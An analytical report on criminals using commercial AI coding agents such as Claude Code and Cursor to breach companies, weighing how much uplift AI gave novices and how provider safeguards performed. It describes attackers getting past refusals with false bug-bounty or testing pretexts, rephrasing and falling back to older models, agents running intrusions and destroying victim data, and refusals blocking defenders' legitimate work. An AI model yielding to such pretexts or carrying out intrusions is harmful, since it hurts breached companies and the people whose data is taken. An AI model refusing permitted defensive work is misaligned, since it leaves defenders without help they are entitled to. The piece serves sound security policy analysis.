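In an editor's note to the OALABS analysis, Sergei argues against making models refuse more. Sergei reverse-engineers software for a living, and false alarms have often interrupted that work. Sergei adds that attackers could probably do everything in the case with a less restrictive model such as Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If so, broader refusals would burden defenders and do little to stop criminals.

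There is good evidence that refusals burden defenders. Claude's blocks even interrupted OALABS's work on the attacker's logs. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026), Helton describes getting a policy violation notice in April after asking Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in new settings for Git, a program that tracks changes to code. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates from the leading models.

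The claim about attackers is harder to test. OpenAI also makes it in its cybersecurity action plan, which says that criminal groups will adopt whatever tools are available. But according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers whose logs Cisco Talos collected mostly used closed models, whatever their skill level. This could mean that open-weight models are worse for hacking, or that closed models refuse so rarely that attackers don't need to switch. Attackers who had already switched to something else would also be less likely to appear in the Talos logs, because the prompt histories came from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini.

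Switching to a weaker open-weight model probably sets a novice back more than an expert, at least as a share of what each can do. The weaker model makes more mistakes. An expert can spot a broken exploit and repair it, but a novice who depends on the model for every technical decision may be stuck. Set-up is a smaller obstacle, because several companies host open-weight models and sell access to them, so a user doesn't need powerful hardware, and the June attacker could already run servers. An expert might still lose more in terms of the damage they could do, since Cisco Talos found that advanced users get much more out of AI than novices do.

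This disadvantage shrinks as open-weight models improve. To repeat the June attacks, an open-weight model only has to match Claude Opus 4.5, which was already out of date when OALABS published. The note's claim about Kimi is a prediction that researchers could test by giving Kimi the attacker's vague instructions on practice copies of the same systems. If Kimi failed where Opus 4.5 had succeeded, refusals by closed models would still be delaying such attacks. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, calls the present a "defender's window", a limited period before advanced offensive capabilities become widely available.

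Driving attackers away from closed models also has a drawback. The provider of a closed model can monitor attackers and cut them off, but the developer of an open-weight model can't see what people do with it on their own hardware.

### Stronger filters and verified access

The attacker used a model that came out before Anthropic's current cyber safeguards. Anthropic introduced its Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals apply for fewer blocks, with Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* set out an early version of the rules, which divided risky requests into two groups. Claude blocked both by default, but verified defenders could request access to the dual-use group, which included exploiting vulnerabilities and building offensive tools. Someone can avoid filters that cover only newer models by using an older one for as long as the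 provider offers it.

Anthropic reported in September that it had found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and said that safeguards greatly reduce Mythos's ability to do harmful cyber tasks. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the safeguards work, because criminals had less time and opportunity to misuse Mythos. It only appeared in April, at first for organisations Anthropic had selected.

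OpenAI took a different approach in the spring, shifting away from restricting what models can do and towards checking who gets the most sensitive capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). By late 2026 both companies had programmes with several levels of access. The table draws on OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

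| Level of access | Main uses | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Finding flaws, analysing malware, responding to incidents | Individuals and organisations |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Developing and checking exploits, security testing | Individuals and organisations |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Individuals and organisations |
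| Anthropic Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users, after a review with the US government |

OpenAI measured how much the level of access matters by giving its models a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or gaining higher permissions on a machine. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5 per cent of them. With Daybreak Blue, which removes the outer filters, it completed 2 per cent, so nearly all the refusals came from the model's own training. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers through Daybreak Red, completed 95 per cent.

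OpenAI's 1.5 per cent figure suggests that the June attacker would have had a much harder time with GPT-5.6 Sol. But it measures how often a model responds to a fixed set of requests. The attacker had months to keep trying and got past most refusals, so the figure probably understates how much help a persistent attacker could get by lying.

On 5 November OpenAI announced a successor, GPT-6 Cyber. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that only a small number of approved customers would get it at first. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. This should help when an agent strays from its client's systems into someone else's, but not when a user lies about the scope, because the model would then stay within the false scope.

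Verification has a similar weakness because it establishes who the tester is but not whether each target's owner has agreed to be tested. Anthropic asks a company's own red team to confirm that someone with authority over the systems will approve each test in advance, but it has to trust the team to keep that promise. Testers who have given a legal name and business registration do have more to lose by breaking it.

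Some criminals also do legitimate security work. Anthropic's September report describes a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment to keep it private. This person claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had also broken into and extorted. Bug bounty hunters can apply for Defense Access. Anthropic bans extortion at every level, but it would have to detect the extortion to enforce the ban.

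The June attacker might have qualified for Defense Access under their own name. An individual needs a paid plan, a government identity document and a description of their security work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access covers the penetration tests and exploit development that the attacker most needed from Claude, but it would have been much harder to get because applicants must be organisations with evidence of real testing work.

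### Stolen accounts

An identity check shows who opened an account. After that, the provider recognises the user by a login token or an API key, and anyone who copies one can act as the owner. The June attacker had stolen a working installation from a real software developer, who would presumably have passed any check. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* reports that Anthropic now asks some ordinary Claude users to prove their identity through a company called Persona, for instance when they try to use certain capabilities. The check makes it harder to open an account under a false name, but it also makes verified accounts more valuable to steal.

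Both companies have tightened their login rules for verified users. Since 1 September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to have a hardware security key, a small device they plug in or tap to log in. For Defense Access, Anthropic limits API keys to seven days. From 15 December, it will stop accepting API keys for Defense Access and require a login method that resists phishing.

A hardware key protects the login itself, so it does little against someone who copies an installation that is already logged in. Credentials that expire quickly are more useful against this. If the developer's login had lasted only seven days, the copy that the attacker made on 16 February would have stopped working by 23 February, unless the attacker found a way to renew it. But an attacker who still controls the victim's server can keep using the agent there, because the owner keeps logging in.

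### What the provider could still have seen

Anthropic and OpenAI process every request on their own servers, no matter who is logged in. The developer's account had been used to design websites. Then it was used from a different hosting company to scan strangers' machines, attack one company after another, and estimate how much ransom their data would bring. A new host or a new project would mean little alone, since developers often change both, but all of these signs together are much harder to explain as honest work.

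The blocked requests could have prompted a wider review. A request to profit from stolen data is a good reason to check what else the account has been used for, even if the filter stopped that request. Anthropic requires members of its verification programme to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and by default people review the automated flags. Some organisations are exempt from retention, so a reviewer would have less evidence in those cases.

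Monitoring has caught attacks before, though not always in time. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity that turned out to be an espionage campaign against roughly 30 targets, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. By then the attackers had already got into a few of the targets. Defenders can have very little time to respond. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attack went from first access to bulk data theft in hours. In another, an attacker used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

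A ban can stop an account from being used again, but the June attacker had several stolen installations and could have switched to another. Banning the developer's account would also have punished a victim. It would have been better to end the account's active logins and warn the developer, who might then have discovered the break-in on their server. To cut off the other stolen installations, the provider could also have looked for other accounts connecting from the attacker's machines.

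## How much of this could the attacker have done without AI?

Nobody repeated the June attacks with the same person and no AI, so the case has no control group. Experiments in biology have included one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The breach is evidence of what the attacker could do with AI, but their performance without it has to be estimated from the tools and help an attacker could get in early 2026 without an agent.

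The estimate also depends on what the attacker would have tried without Claude. They could have picked easier targets than these 14 companies, or sent fraudulent emails instead of attacking servers. If the outcome is the number of companies breached, a fair comparison has to include those options.

It makes no difference here whether Kimi could have done the same work, as OALABS suggest, because Kimi is also AI.

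### Ready-made exploits

Sceptics can start with the flaws themselves. For most of the known flaws that the published accounts name, exploit code was already public.

CitrixBleed 2 is a flaw in NetScaler, equipment that many companies use to let staff log in from outside the office. *PoC Exploits Available for Citrix NetScaler ADC and NetScaler Gateway Flaw CVE-2025-5777* (2025), a bulletin from the health-care security network H-ISAC, warned on 9 July 2025 that exploit code was public and that the flaw was not complicated to exploit. The first dated break-in of the June case came almost seven months later, on 2 February 2026. The Hacker News (2025) reports that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities under attack in July 2025 and gave agencies 24 hours to fix it. The internet company Akamai saw a sharp rise in scanning after the details were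 published, so many other people were looking for the same machines. HEAL Security's account of the case names the original CitrixBleed, from 2023, which attackers had known about for even longer.

The flaw in Livewire, a toolkit for building websites, was newer. Synacktiv (2025), the security company that reported the flaw, says it was fixed on 17 July 2025 and the details were published on 23 December. The attacker's first dated break-in came about six weeks after the details were published. A tool that automates the attack was also public, according to Red Hot Cyber. Researchers had published exploits for PwnKit and Dirty Pipe in 2022.

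Skilled programmers had already published exploit code for these flaws online, which makes Claude's exploit writing weaker evidence of uplift. If Claude wrote its own version of code the attacker could have downloaded, it saved them some time but didn't give them a new ability.

But published exploit code often fails. It may have been written for a different version of the software, or it may only demonstrate that a flaw exists without giving the user control of the machine. The session logs should show how often this happened. The sceptics are probably right about the break-ins if public code mostly worked the first time, but probably wrong if Claude repeatedly had to fix or adapt it, because the attacker showed no sign of being able to do that alone.

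A company that was still vulnerable to CitrixBleed 2 in February 2026 had left a widely publicised flaw open for more than six months. It had probably neglected other security work too, so a simpler attack might also have worked.

### Unskilled intruders before coding agents

People with little skill broke into large companies long before AI agents could do it for them. In October 2015, attackers stole the personal data of 156,959 customers of TalkTalk, a British telecoms company. *TalkTalk cyber attack*, by Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, attributes the theft to SQL injection, in which an attacker gets a website to pass unauthorised commands to its database. Defenders had understood this kind of attack for more than ten years. TalkTalk was also running outdated database software with a bug that could have been fixed over three and a half years earlier. Attackers had used the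 same method twice earlier that year, but the company took no action because it wasn't monitoring the targeted pages.

A teenager found the weakness in TalkTalk's site using "legitimate software" and posted the details online, after which the site was attacked more than 14,000 times, according to HuffPost UK's *TalkTalk Data Hack Boy Given Rehabilitation Order And Has Tech Devices Seized* (2016). He told the court that he had been showing off to his friends. He also targeted the websites of two universities, according to Out-Law News (2016). TalkTalk put the cost of the attack at £42 million.

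The TalkTalk case is good evidence that an amateur with ordinary software can find a way into a badly maintained system. It is weaker evidence that one amateur could carry out a whole intrusion, since the teenager shared the flaw with strangers and made no money from it.

A closer match is a campaign that *Get Rich or Die Trying* (Lechtik, 2017) traces to a man in his mid-twenties working alone near the Nigerian capital. Check Point, the security company that investigated him, describes him as "relatively unskilled". In about four months he targeted more than 4,000 organisations with crude emails that claimed to come from the oil company Saudi Aramco. Some asked for bank details, and others carried old malware that was easy to find online. He collected the addresses with free software and sent the same message to many targets at once. He infected 14 companies, coincidentally the same number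 as in the June case, and earned thousands of dollars.

So 14 companies is not, by itself, too many for one person with little skill and no AI. But the June attacker broke into servers and copied entire databases, while the man in Nigeria relied on an employee opening an attachment, a method that takes no knowledge of software flaws. Only about 0.35 per cent of the organisations he targeted were infected.

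Lechtik pointed out that the malware also gave the man in Nigeria access to company data that could be worth far more than he had earned, and asked what would happen when attackers like him realised this. The man may have missed a much larger profit because nobody told him what the data was worth. In the June case, Claude estimated the value of each victim's data, but as far as the logs show, the attacker earned nothing.

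### What older tools leave to the attacker

The reply to the sceptics is that having the tools isn't enough for an intrusion, because the attacker also has to know what to do after each step. A scanner may list 30 possible flaws on a machine, and the user has to decide which ones are worth trying. An exploit may fail without a useful explanation. Ordinary database software will copy every table for someone with the right password, but the user has to work out which table holds the customers' bank details.

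An attacker who exploits CitrixBleed 2, for example, can obtain session tokens, the temporary credentials of people already logged in, according to H-ISAC. A beginner could run the public code and get a token, but not know how to use it to reach a company's databases. Claude could suggest the next step, carry it out and deal with whatever went wrong.

Anthropic (2026) makes a broad version of this argument in its September threat report. It describes several attackers who used AI to sustain campaigns against many victims, and says that even a year earlier such campaigns would have taken many skilled operators. This is the judgement of investigators who saw the attacks, but they had no comparison group either. The claim can't be true of every campaign with many victims, since one man with old malware ran one in 2017. It is more plausible for campaigns in which the attacker has to exploit different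 systems and sort through large amounts of stolen data.

Beginners could also pay other people for the skills they lacked. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of underground cybercrime communities, describes how this market developed. Criminal tools used to be hard to operate, so people began charging to help buyers set them up. Sellers then found it more profitable to run the tools themselves and offer the result as a service. Some groups now specialise in breaking into companies and others in renting out hijacked machines.

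This weakens the claim that only AI can take a beginner from one stage to the next. But an agent was probably much easier for the June attacker to get than a competent human accomplice. Hiring a criminal requires money and some confidence that the seller won't take it and do nothing, and the attacker seems not to have known the market for such help well. The stolen copies of Claude gave them free help at any hour.

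Hughes and colleagues also found that low-skilled criminals got little benefit from AI coding tools compared with pre-made scripts. Their data end in 2025, so this may have changed by the time of the attacks. The finding is still a reason not to assume that a beginner with an agent does better than one with a good script.

### Which argument is stronger at each stage

The sceptics are mostly right that the attacker could have found targets without AI. Shodan and free scanners existed long before coding agents, and the attacker supplied the searches and address ranges. Claude helped interpret the results, which probably saved a lot of time, but someone with one working exploit can search for every machine that runs the affected program without that help.

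Both arguments have some merit when it comes to the break-ins. Without AI, the attacker could probably still have used public exploits that worked unchanged, but probably couldn't have repaired the ones that didn't or worked out which of several flaws applied. The published accounts don't show how many of the 14 breaches were of each kind, and some may have started with a password the attacker already had.

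The case for uplift is strongest once the attacker is inside a company's network. Each network is different, so a beginner can copy less from a tutorial. Free tools can search a machine for passwords, but somebody still has to work out what each password opens and whether it is worth trying, which Claude did at one company after another.

Anyone with a database's password can copy the data fairly easily. Understanding the data is harder, and Claude probably helped a lot with this, but the help only matters if the attacker can then use or sell the data.

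The attempts to make money give little support to either argument. Claude gave the attacker a list of schemes, but the logs contain no confirmation that any of them brought in income, while the man in Nigeria made money without AI.

The attacker could probably have breached some of the companies without an agent, by using public exploits or fraudulent emails. But they would probably have breached fewer in the same few months and taken less from each. This is a guess based on what the attacker seemed to know. If they hid some skill, or got help that the logs don't record, the difference would probably be smaller.

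### A worked example

Small improvements at each stage can add up to a large improvement in the whole attack. Suppose that an intrusion has five stages, that the attacker must pass all of them, and that the stages are independent, so that passing one doesn't change the chance of passing the next. The chance of completing the attack is then the product of the five chances:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

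The percentages in the table are invented to show how the arithmetic works. They are not estimates for the June attacker.

| Situation | Each of the first four stages | Making money | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 50% | 50% | 3% |
| Agent helps at every stage | 90% | 90% | 59% |
| No agent, money is hard to make | 50% | 5% | 0.3% |
| Agent helps at every stage except making money | 90% | 5% | 3.3% |

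An agent that raises the chance of success at every stage from 50 to 90 per cent makes the whole attack about 19 times as likely to succeed. So the agent could matter a great deal even if the sceptics are right that a beginner had a reasonable chance at each stage alone. If the chance of making money stays at 5 per cent while the other stages improve, the attack becomes about ten times as likely to succeed but still fails almost 97 per cent of the time.

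The figure of 14 companies in the June case counts breaches, not profitable crimes, so only the first four stages are relevant. In the example, the chance of passing all four is about 6 per cent without the agent and 66 per cent with it. To expect 14 successful thefts of data, the attacker would have to try 224 companies without the agent but only about 21 with it. Either success rate could therefore produce 14 breaches, and we can't tell which applied without knowing how many companies the attacker tried.

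The example also shows that the agent could have been useful even though the attacker apparently made no profit. With a 5 per cent chance of making money from each of 14 victims, the attacker would have about a 49 per cent chance of making money from none of them, even if the agent had been extremely helpful up to that point.

However, the assumption of independence matters a lot. A company that neglects its updates probably also has weak passwords and poor monitoring, so an attacker who gets through one stage there is likely to get through the next. Suppose that half of all companies are neglected, with a 90 per cent chance of success at each of the five stages, and the other half are well defended, with a 10 per cent chance. The average chance at each stage is still 50 per cent, but the attacker now gets through all five about 30 per cent of the time without an agent, almost entirely against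 the neglected companies. An agent that raised the chance to 90 per cent at every stage in every company would only double the success rate, to 59 per cent.

If all 14 companies had neglected their security, the attacker might have got into many of them without AI, as the sceptical argument holds. The agent probably contributed much more if some were well defended. The published accounts don't show how well defended the companies were.

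Murray and colleagues use the same kind of multiplication in nine detailed models of cyberattacks, each with a baseline in which attackers use little or no AI. In seven of the nine, the AI available when they did the work increased the total risk. AI doesn't consistently help low-level attackers more than high-level ones in these models, but it seems to help more with getting in, running malicious code and causing damage than with the other steps.

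The result for getting in counts against the sceptics at the step where their argument is strongest. But it is an estimate across several kinds of attack, and it may not hold for a known flaw with a public exploit. Its inputs were judgements by experts and by AI models playing experts, and the researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

### The attempts that nobody counted

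Nobody has established how many companies the June attacker tried and failed to breach. If there were six failures, the success rate was 70 per cent. If there were 1,986, it was 0.7 per cent, only twice the rate of the man in Nigeria who used crude emails.

The session logs could narrow this down. OALABS collected more than 1,000 sessions, over 70 for each breached company, but the session count is a poor guide to the number of failures. One break-in can take many sessions, one session can cover several targets, and some sessions had nothing to do with hacking. A list of every organisation the agents attacked, with how far each attack got, would be a better guide. That list would need a rule for whether a quick scan counts as an attempt, since including every scanned address would make the success rate look tiny.

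Even a complete count would describe only this attacker, and there is good reason to think they aren't typical. The case is public because they put their agents on a stranger's server, and the owner noticed and happened to know malware researchers. A more careful attacker would have kept the agents on a machine they controlled. The victims might have discovered the break-in, but they would not have found a full record of the attacker's instructions to Claude.

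Beginners who fail are also hard to detect. Someone who spends a weekend failing to hack companies with an agent steals no data and probably prompts no investigation, and their logs stay on their own computer. The public record may therefore be missing both competent attackers who used AI well and incompetent ones it didn't help enough.

Larger collections of logs, like the one Cisco Talos gathered, partly share this problem because they also depend on attackers' mistakes. If careless attackers tend to be less skilled, the collections will contain a larger share of low-skilled attackers than there really is, and AI will look more like a tool for beginners than it is. The collections could still miss most beginners who fail, if those beginners never put an agent on a machine that a researcher examines.

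These biases make it very hard to estimate the total number of successful beginners from one case. If one in five is careless enough to be exposed like this, one public case would suggest about five successes, but if one in 500 is, it would suggest about 500. Nobody knows which figure is closer, or how many beginners tried.

Hughes and colleagues warn that striking individual cases may only show someone trying a new tool that never causes harm on a large scale, and that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. The June attacks did harm the companies whose databases were copied, but there is no evidence that the attacker had found a reliable way to earn a living, or one that other criminals would want to imitate.

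### What one case can prove

If the OALABS account is accurate, a person who seemed unable to write exploits used a commercial agent to break into real companies and steal their data. That would disprove the claims that agents can do this only on practice systems or only for experts.

But the case doesn't show how often other beginners would succeed, or how large the uplift was. The published evidence doesn't rule out that the attacker would have breached 11 of the 14 companies without AI, in which case the agents added three, or only one, in which case they added 13.

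## How does the case compare with other attackers who used commercial AI agents?

By the end of 2026, security researchers had recovered the working files of several other criminals who attacked companies and governments with commercial AI. Some of this evidence fills gaps in the June record, because one investigator could count failed attempts and another described in detail what the attacker could not do. The cases also help distinguish two uses of AI that are hard to tell apart in the June breach. Some attackers used it for work that seems to have been beyond their own abilities, while others used it to do familiar work against hundreds of victims at once.

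### The forerunners of 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) reports that people still directed operations of that kind closely. In the espionage operation it describes, which had roughly 30 targets, Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

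The espionage campaign tells us little about uplift to novices, although it would be a very strong case of uplift if judged by the agent's share of the work. The Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic holds responsible chose the targets and built a system that had Claude attack them in small steps. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* points out that the group used familiar open-source tools and put its effort into connecting them to Claude. People who can build such a system could presumably have broken into companies without it, only more slowly. Anthropic adds that less experienced groups can now potentially carry out similar attacks, but this campaign doesn't test that prediction.

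Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic published no technical traces of the attack, such as addresses or files that other investigators could look for, and that independent researchers disputed its account for this reason. The criminal cases of 2026 are better documented because people outside the AI companies found the attackers' own files.

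### Nine Mexican government agencies

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, an attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican federal and state agencies. The Israeli company Gambit Security discovered the case because the attacker's conversations with Claude were accessible online, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT*.

Claude Code wrote exploits, mapped the agencies' networks and gained higher permissions. A program of more than 17,000 lines sent data from 305 internal servers to GPT-4.1, which produced 2,597 reports on how the servers were set up. The attacker used those reports to decide what to ask Claude next. In the June breach, Claude did both the break-ins and most of the analysis.

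The attacker who targeted government computers typed 1,088 instructions over 34 sessions, and the AI ran 5,317 commands in response, about five per instruction. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* reports that Claude Code ran about 75 per cent of the remote commands sent to those computers. The rest presumably came from the attacker or from ordinary scripts. The logs from the June breach could also be missing commands that the AI didn't run.

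Claude refused some requests at first. The attacker claimed to be taking part in a bug bounty programme, supplied a hacking manual of more than 1,000 lines, and rephrased whatever Claude turned down.

According to Hackread, the attacker accessed 195 million taxpayer records at Mexico's federal tax authority and took more than 220 million civil records in Mexico City. In the state of Jalisco, the attacker reached 37 database servers, some of which held health records and information about victims of domestic violence. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the taxpayer records must include businesses, people who have died or duplicates.

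Accounts of the case disagree on several points:

- **How many attackers there were.** Check Point Research and Hackread describe one person, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions* describes a small group.
- **How many victims there were.** Paganini (2026), in *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, counted ten agencies and a financial institution. That was on 1 March, before Gambit published its technical report in April, so Gambit may have revised the number.
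- **How much the attacker took.** Paganini gives a total of 150 gigabytes. Spread over 195 million records, that is about 770 characters each, which is enough for a name, an address and a tax number, so the two figures are compatible. But Hackread writes that the attacker accessed the taxpayer records, while SC Media writes that they were stolen.
- **Whether it happened at all.** SC Media reports that the tax authority and the national electoral institute dismissed the reported breach. The recovered logs are hard to explain if nobody got in anywhere, but they are weaker evidence about exactly which databases the attacker copied.

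The accounts include no assessment of the attacker's skill. The attacker linked two models so that one decided what the other should do next, which probably required some knowledge of programming, although Claude may have written most of the code. The exploits were for 20 flaws already listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and Gambit's researchers thought the agencies had updated their software and changed their passwords too rarely. The attacker also built a service for creating fake tax certificates, which was a more definite plan for making money than anything in the June logs.

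Check Point Research compares the result to the work of an advanced team. The result is good evidence of speed and scale, since one person or a small group explored nine organisations in about seven weeks. It doesn't show whether the same people could have broken into one agency without Claude.

### FortiGate firewalls

Amazon's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) gives the best description of a low-skilled attacker. It describes a Russian-speaking person or small group who broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in more than 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. Amazon's researchers found the attacker's tools on a server, where the attacker had also left their plans, source code and victims' settings for anyone to read.

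The attacker searched for firewalls whose administration pages were reachable from the internet and tried common passwords, which worked where the owner had not required a second proof of identity. The attacker didn't exploit any flaw in the firewalls, and people were guessing passwords this way with ordinary scripts long before AI, so the number of firewalls breached is weak evidence of how much AI helped. There were also fewer victims than firewalls, because some organisations owned several of the devices.

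The later steps were harder. The attacker used AI-written programs to extract passwords and descriptions of the internal networks from the firewalls' settings. They then entered those networks and, in several organisations, copied the complete database of staff login credentials. They also targeted backup servers, which criminals often do before encrypting a victim's files and demanding a ransom. Amazon saw this as preparation for ransomware but doesn't describe any ransomware attack that followed.

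Amazon rates the attacker's own technical ability as low to medium. The attacker could run standard tools and automate routine tasks, but couldn't compile custom exploits, work out why an exploit had failed or improvise when the usual approach didn't work. Their notes record repeated failures, either because the victim had patched the flaw or because the flaw didn't affect the victim's version of the software. When they met a well-defended network, they moved on to an easier one.

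These are the problems that a coding agent should help with most. The FortiGate attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write plans, programs and commands but, from Amazon's description, seems to have carried out much of the work personally. The commands were technically accurate, but the attacker got stuck when the victim's network didn't match the plan. The June attacker apparently couldn't repair an exploit either, but had an agent that could. The contrast suggests that the June attacker gained more from the agent's ability to respond to its own failures than from the model's knowledge of hacking. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on only two attackers, who had different targets and perhaps different models.

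Amazon's article doesn't name the AI services the attacker used. A forum repost with the same title, *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, names Claude and DeepSeek, but a repost is weak evidence for a detail missing from the original.

Amazon says the attacker reached a scale that used to require a much larger and more skilled team. It bases this partly on the volume and variety of the programs on the server. But it also found that the main program was crude and failed on unusual inputs, so the number of programs probably overstates the skill such a team would have needed.

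### A ransomware group with Cursor

In August 2026, Gambit reported on Aur0ra, a new ransomware group that had used Cursor, a coding agent owned by SpaceX. Satter's *Russian-Speaking Cybercriminals Used SpaceX's Cursor AI Tool to Hack Seven Firms* (2026) reports that the victims were a Belgian chemical company and at least six other firms. The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026) counts targets rather than victims, so both figures can be right if some of the attacks failed.

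The evidence again came from a server that the attackers had left open by mistake. Gambit used it to study 28 Cursor sessions by one or more members of the group, according to The Moscow Times' *Русскоязычные хакеры взломали 7 компаний с помощью ИИ от Илона Маска* (2026). A second security company, CloudSEK, published a report on the same day, and Reuters itself examined data from the case, whereas the June breach has no comparable second source.

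Meduza's *Reuters* (2026) reports that the group told Cursor the attacks were a test, as the June attacker did with his agents. But this group divided the work differently. The operators gave Cursor credentials or an existing route into the network before it started, so it didn't have to find a way in. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) describes how Cursor then moved through the victims' networks towards administrator control of all their machines.

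LeMagIT's *Ransomware : comment Aurora met à profit l'IA* (2026) reports that Aurora combined AI agents with the usual methods of ransomware criminals. Its operators were experienced, so the case isn't evidence that AI helps novices. But it shows that they were willing to let an agent, Cursor, do the work inside a company's network, which is probably where the June attacker needed the most help. If Cursor had done this work badly, they could have gone back to doing it by hand.

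### Online retailers

Gambit's September report is about a criminal who wrote instructions in Chinese and attacked online shops. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) counts 105 attacks between 10 and 15 September alone, and at least 27 companies that the attacker compromised to varying degrees. Reuters puts the number of companies at 25.

The attacker combined three open-source programs that run AI models as agents. Strix looked for weaknesses in a company's websites. Cairn took a target and a goal, such as administrator access, and kept trying for hours until it succeeded, ran out of time or the attacker stopped it. Hermes coordinated the campaign and did some of the hacking itself.

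Most of the models were Chinese. Strix used GLM 5.2 and later a DeepSeek model, and Cairn used a cheaper DeepSeek model. InternetUA's *Хакер за допомогою ШІ-агентів викрав дані понад 600 тисяч банківських карток* (2026) also lists Kimi, the open-weight model that OALABS's editor thought could have done the work in the June case. GLM is open-weight too, and DeepSeek usually releases its models' weights. The campaign therefore supports the editor's argument that attackers have other models to use, at least if they are as skilled as this operator. Hermes ran on Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models had refused its requests. The newer safeguards therefore had some effect, but the attacker avoided them by choosing an older model.

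Over 260 Hermes sessions the attacker typed 1,951 instructions, between seven and eight per session, and most were a few words long. The attacker told the agent that it had put a script in the wrong place on a web page, asked whether some inserted code was too conspicuous, and sometimes specified what to test first. Someone who could not read the code would have had trouble noticing the misplaced script, so this attacker knew at least some web development. OALABS's description of the June attacker gives little reason to expect that person to correct the AI in this way.

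The attacker also had a much clearer route to money. They took at least 600,000 unexpired card records from two companies and put card-stealing code on the websites of five, though InternetUA reports 19 sites. Criminals have traded stolen cards for decades, so this data had an established market. In one case the agent destroyed a victim's data while trying to remove its traces, which a criminal who wants to stay unnoticed would be unlikely to choose.

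Gambit found the stolen data on the attacker's server and confirmed from outside that the card-stealing code was, or had been, on victims' websites. The published evidence on the June breach includes neither kind of check. Where Gambit had no other evidence, it relied on the agents' reports of success, and it says a few errors are possible. The attacker had deleted 57 of the 105 attack projects before Gambit could analyse them, so the true number of victims may well be higher.

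### The attacker with more than 1,200 targets

After reading Gambit's report, Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge searched the internet for Cairn control panels that their owners had left open. *Inside Cairn* (Fagerland, 2026) describes more than 20 that were probably in criminal use. Fourteen of them, with over 1,100 attack projects, seemed to belong to one Chinese-language operation. *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) reports that at least three separate attackers had misused Cairn.

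Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters article, gives the fullest figures for the Chinese-language attacker. Starting on 25 September, the attacker's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and got into more than 100. A successful attack typically took about 23 hours. The attacker used both DeepSeek and Claude Code and spent roughly $5,000, or about $50 per breach.

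Cairn divides an attack into steps. The attacker gives it a starting point and a goal, and the agents record what they discover and what they plan to try next. All the agents working on that target can read the discoveries, and a person can add hints. In this campaign the attacker described their preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. Fagerland found that even the assignment of targets seemed largely automatic. A typical task contained shopping sites that another program had already confirmed could take orders from visitors.

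Nobody has established a success rate for the June breach, but this case has one because the failures were recorded too. It was a little over 8 per cent, or about one site in 12. That is far higher than the 0.35 per cent the man in Nigeria managed with crude emails, but the methods are too different for the gap to show how much AI helped.

The time required is better evidence. At about 23 hours each, 100 successful attacks take about 2,300 hours, not counting failures. The attacker had been working for about three weeks, which contain roughly 500 hours. No single person, however skilled, could have done this by hand at the same pace.

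The agents also did some difficult work. In one attack they found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched public records for related systems and found a control panel. They reported that after hours of trial and error they had used a subtle flaw in it to run commands on the server. Fagerland, who has worked in security for almost 30 years, told Reuters, "It's not script kiddie stuff." That remark describes the agents' work, and we can infer little from it about the attacker, who might have been a professional saving time or someone who could never have found the flaw.

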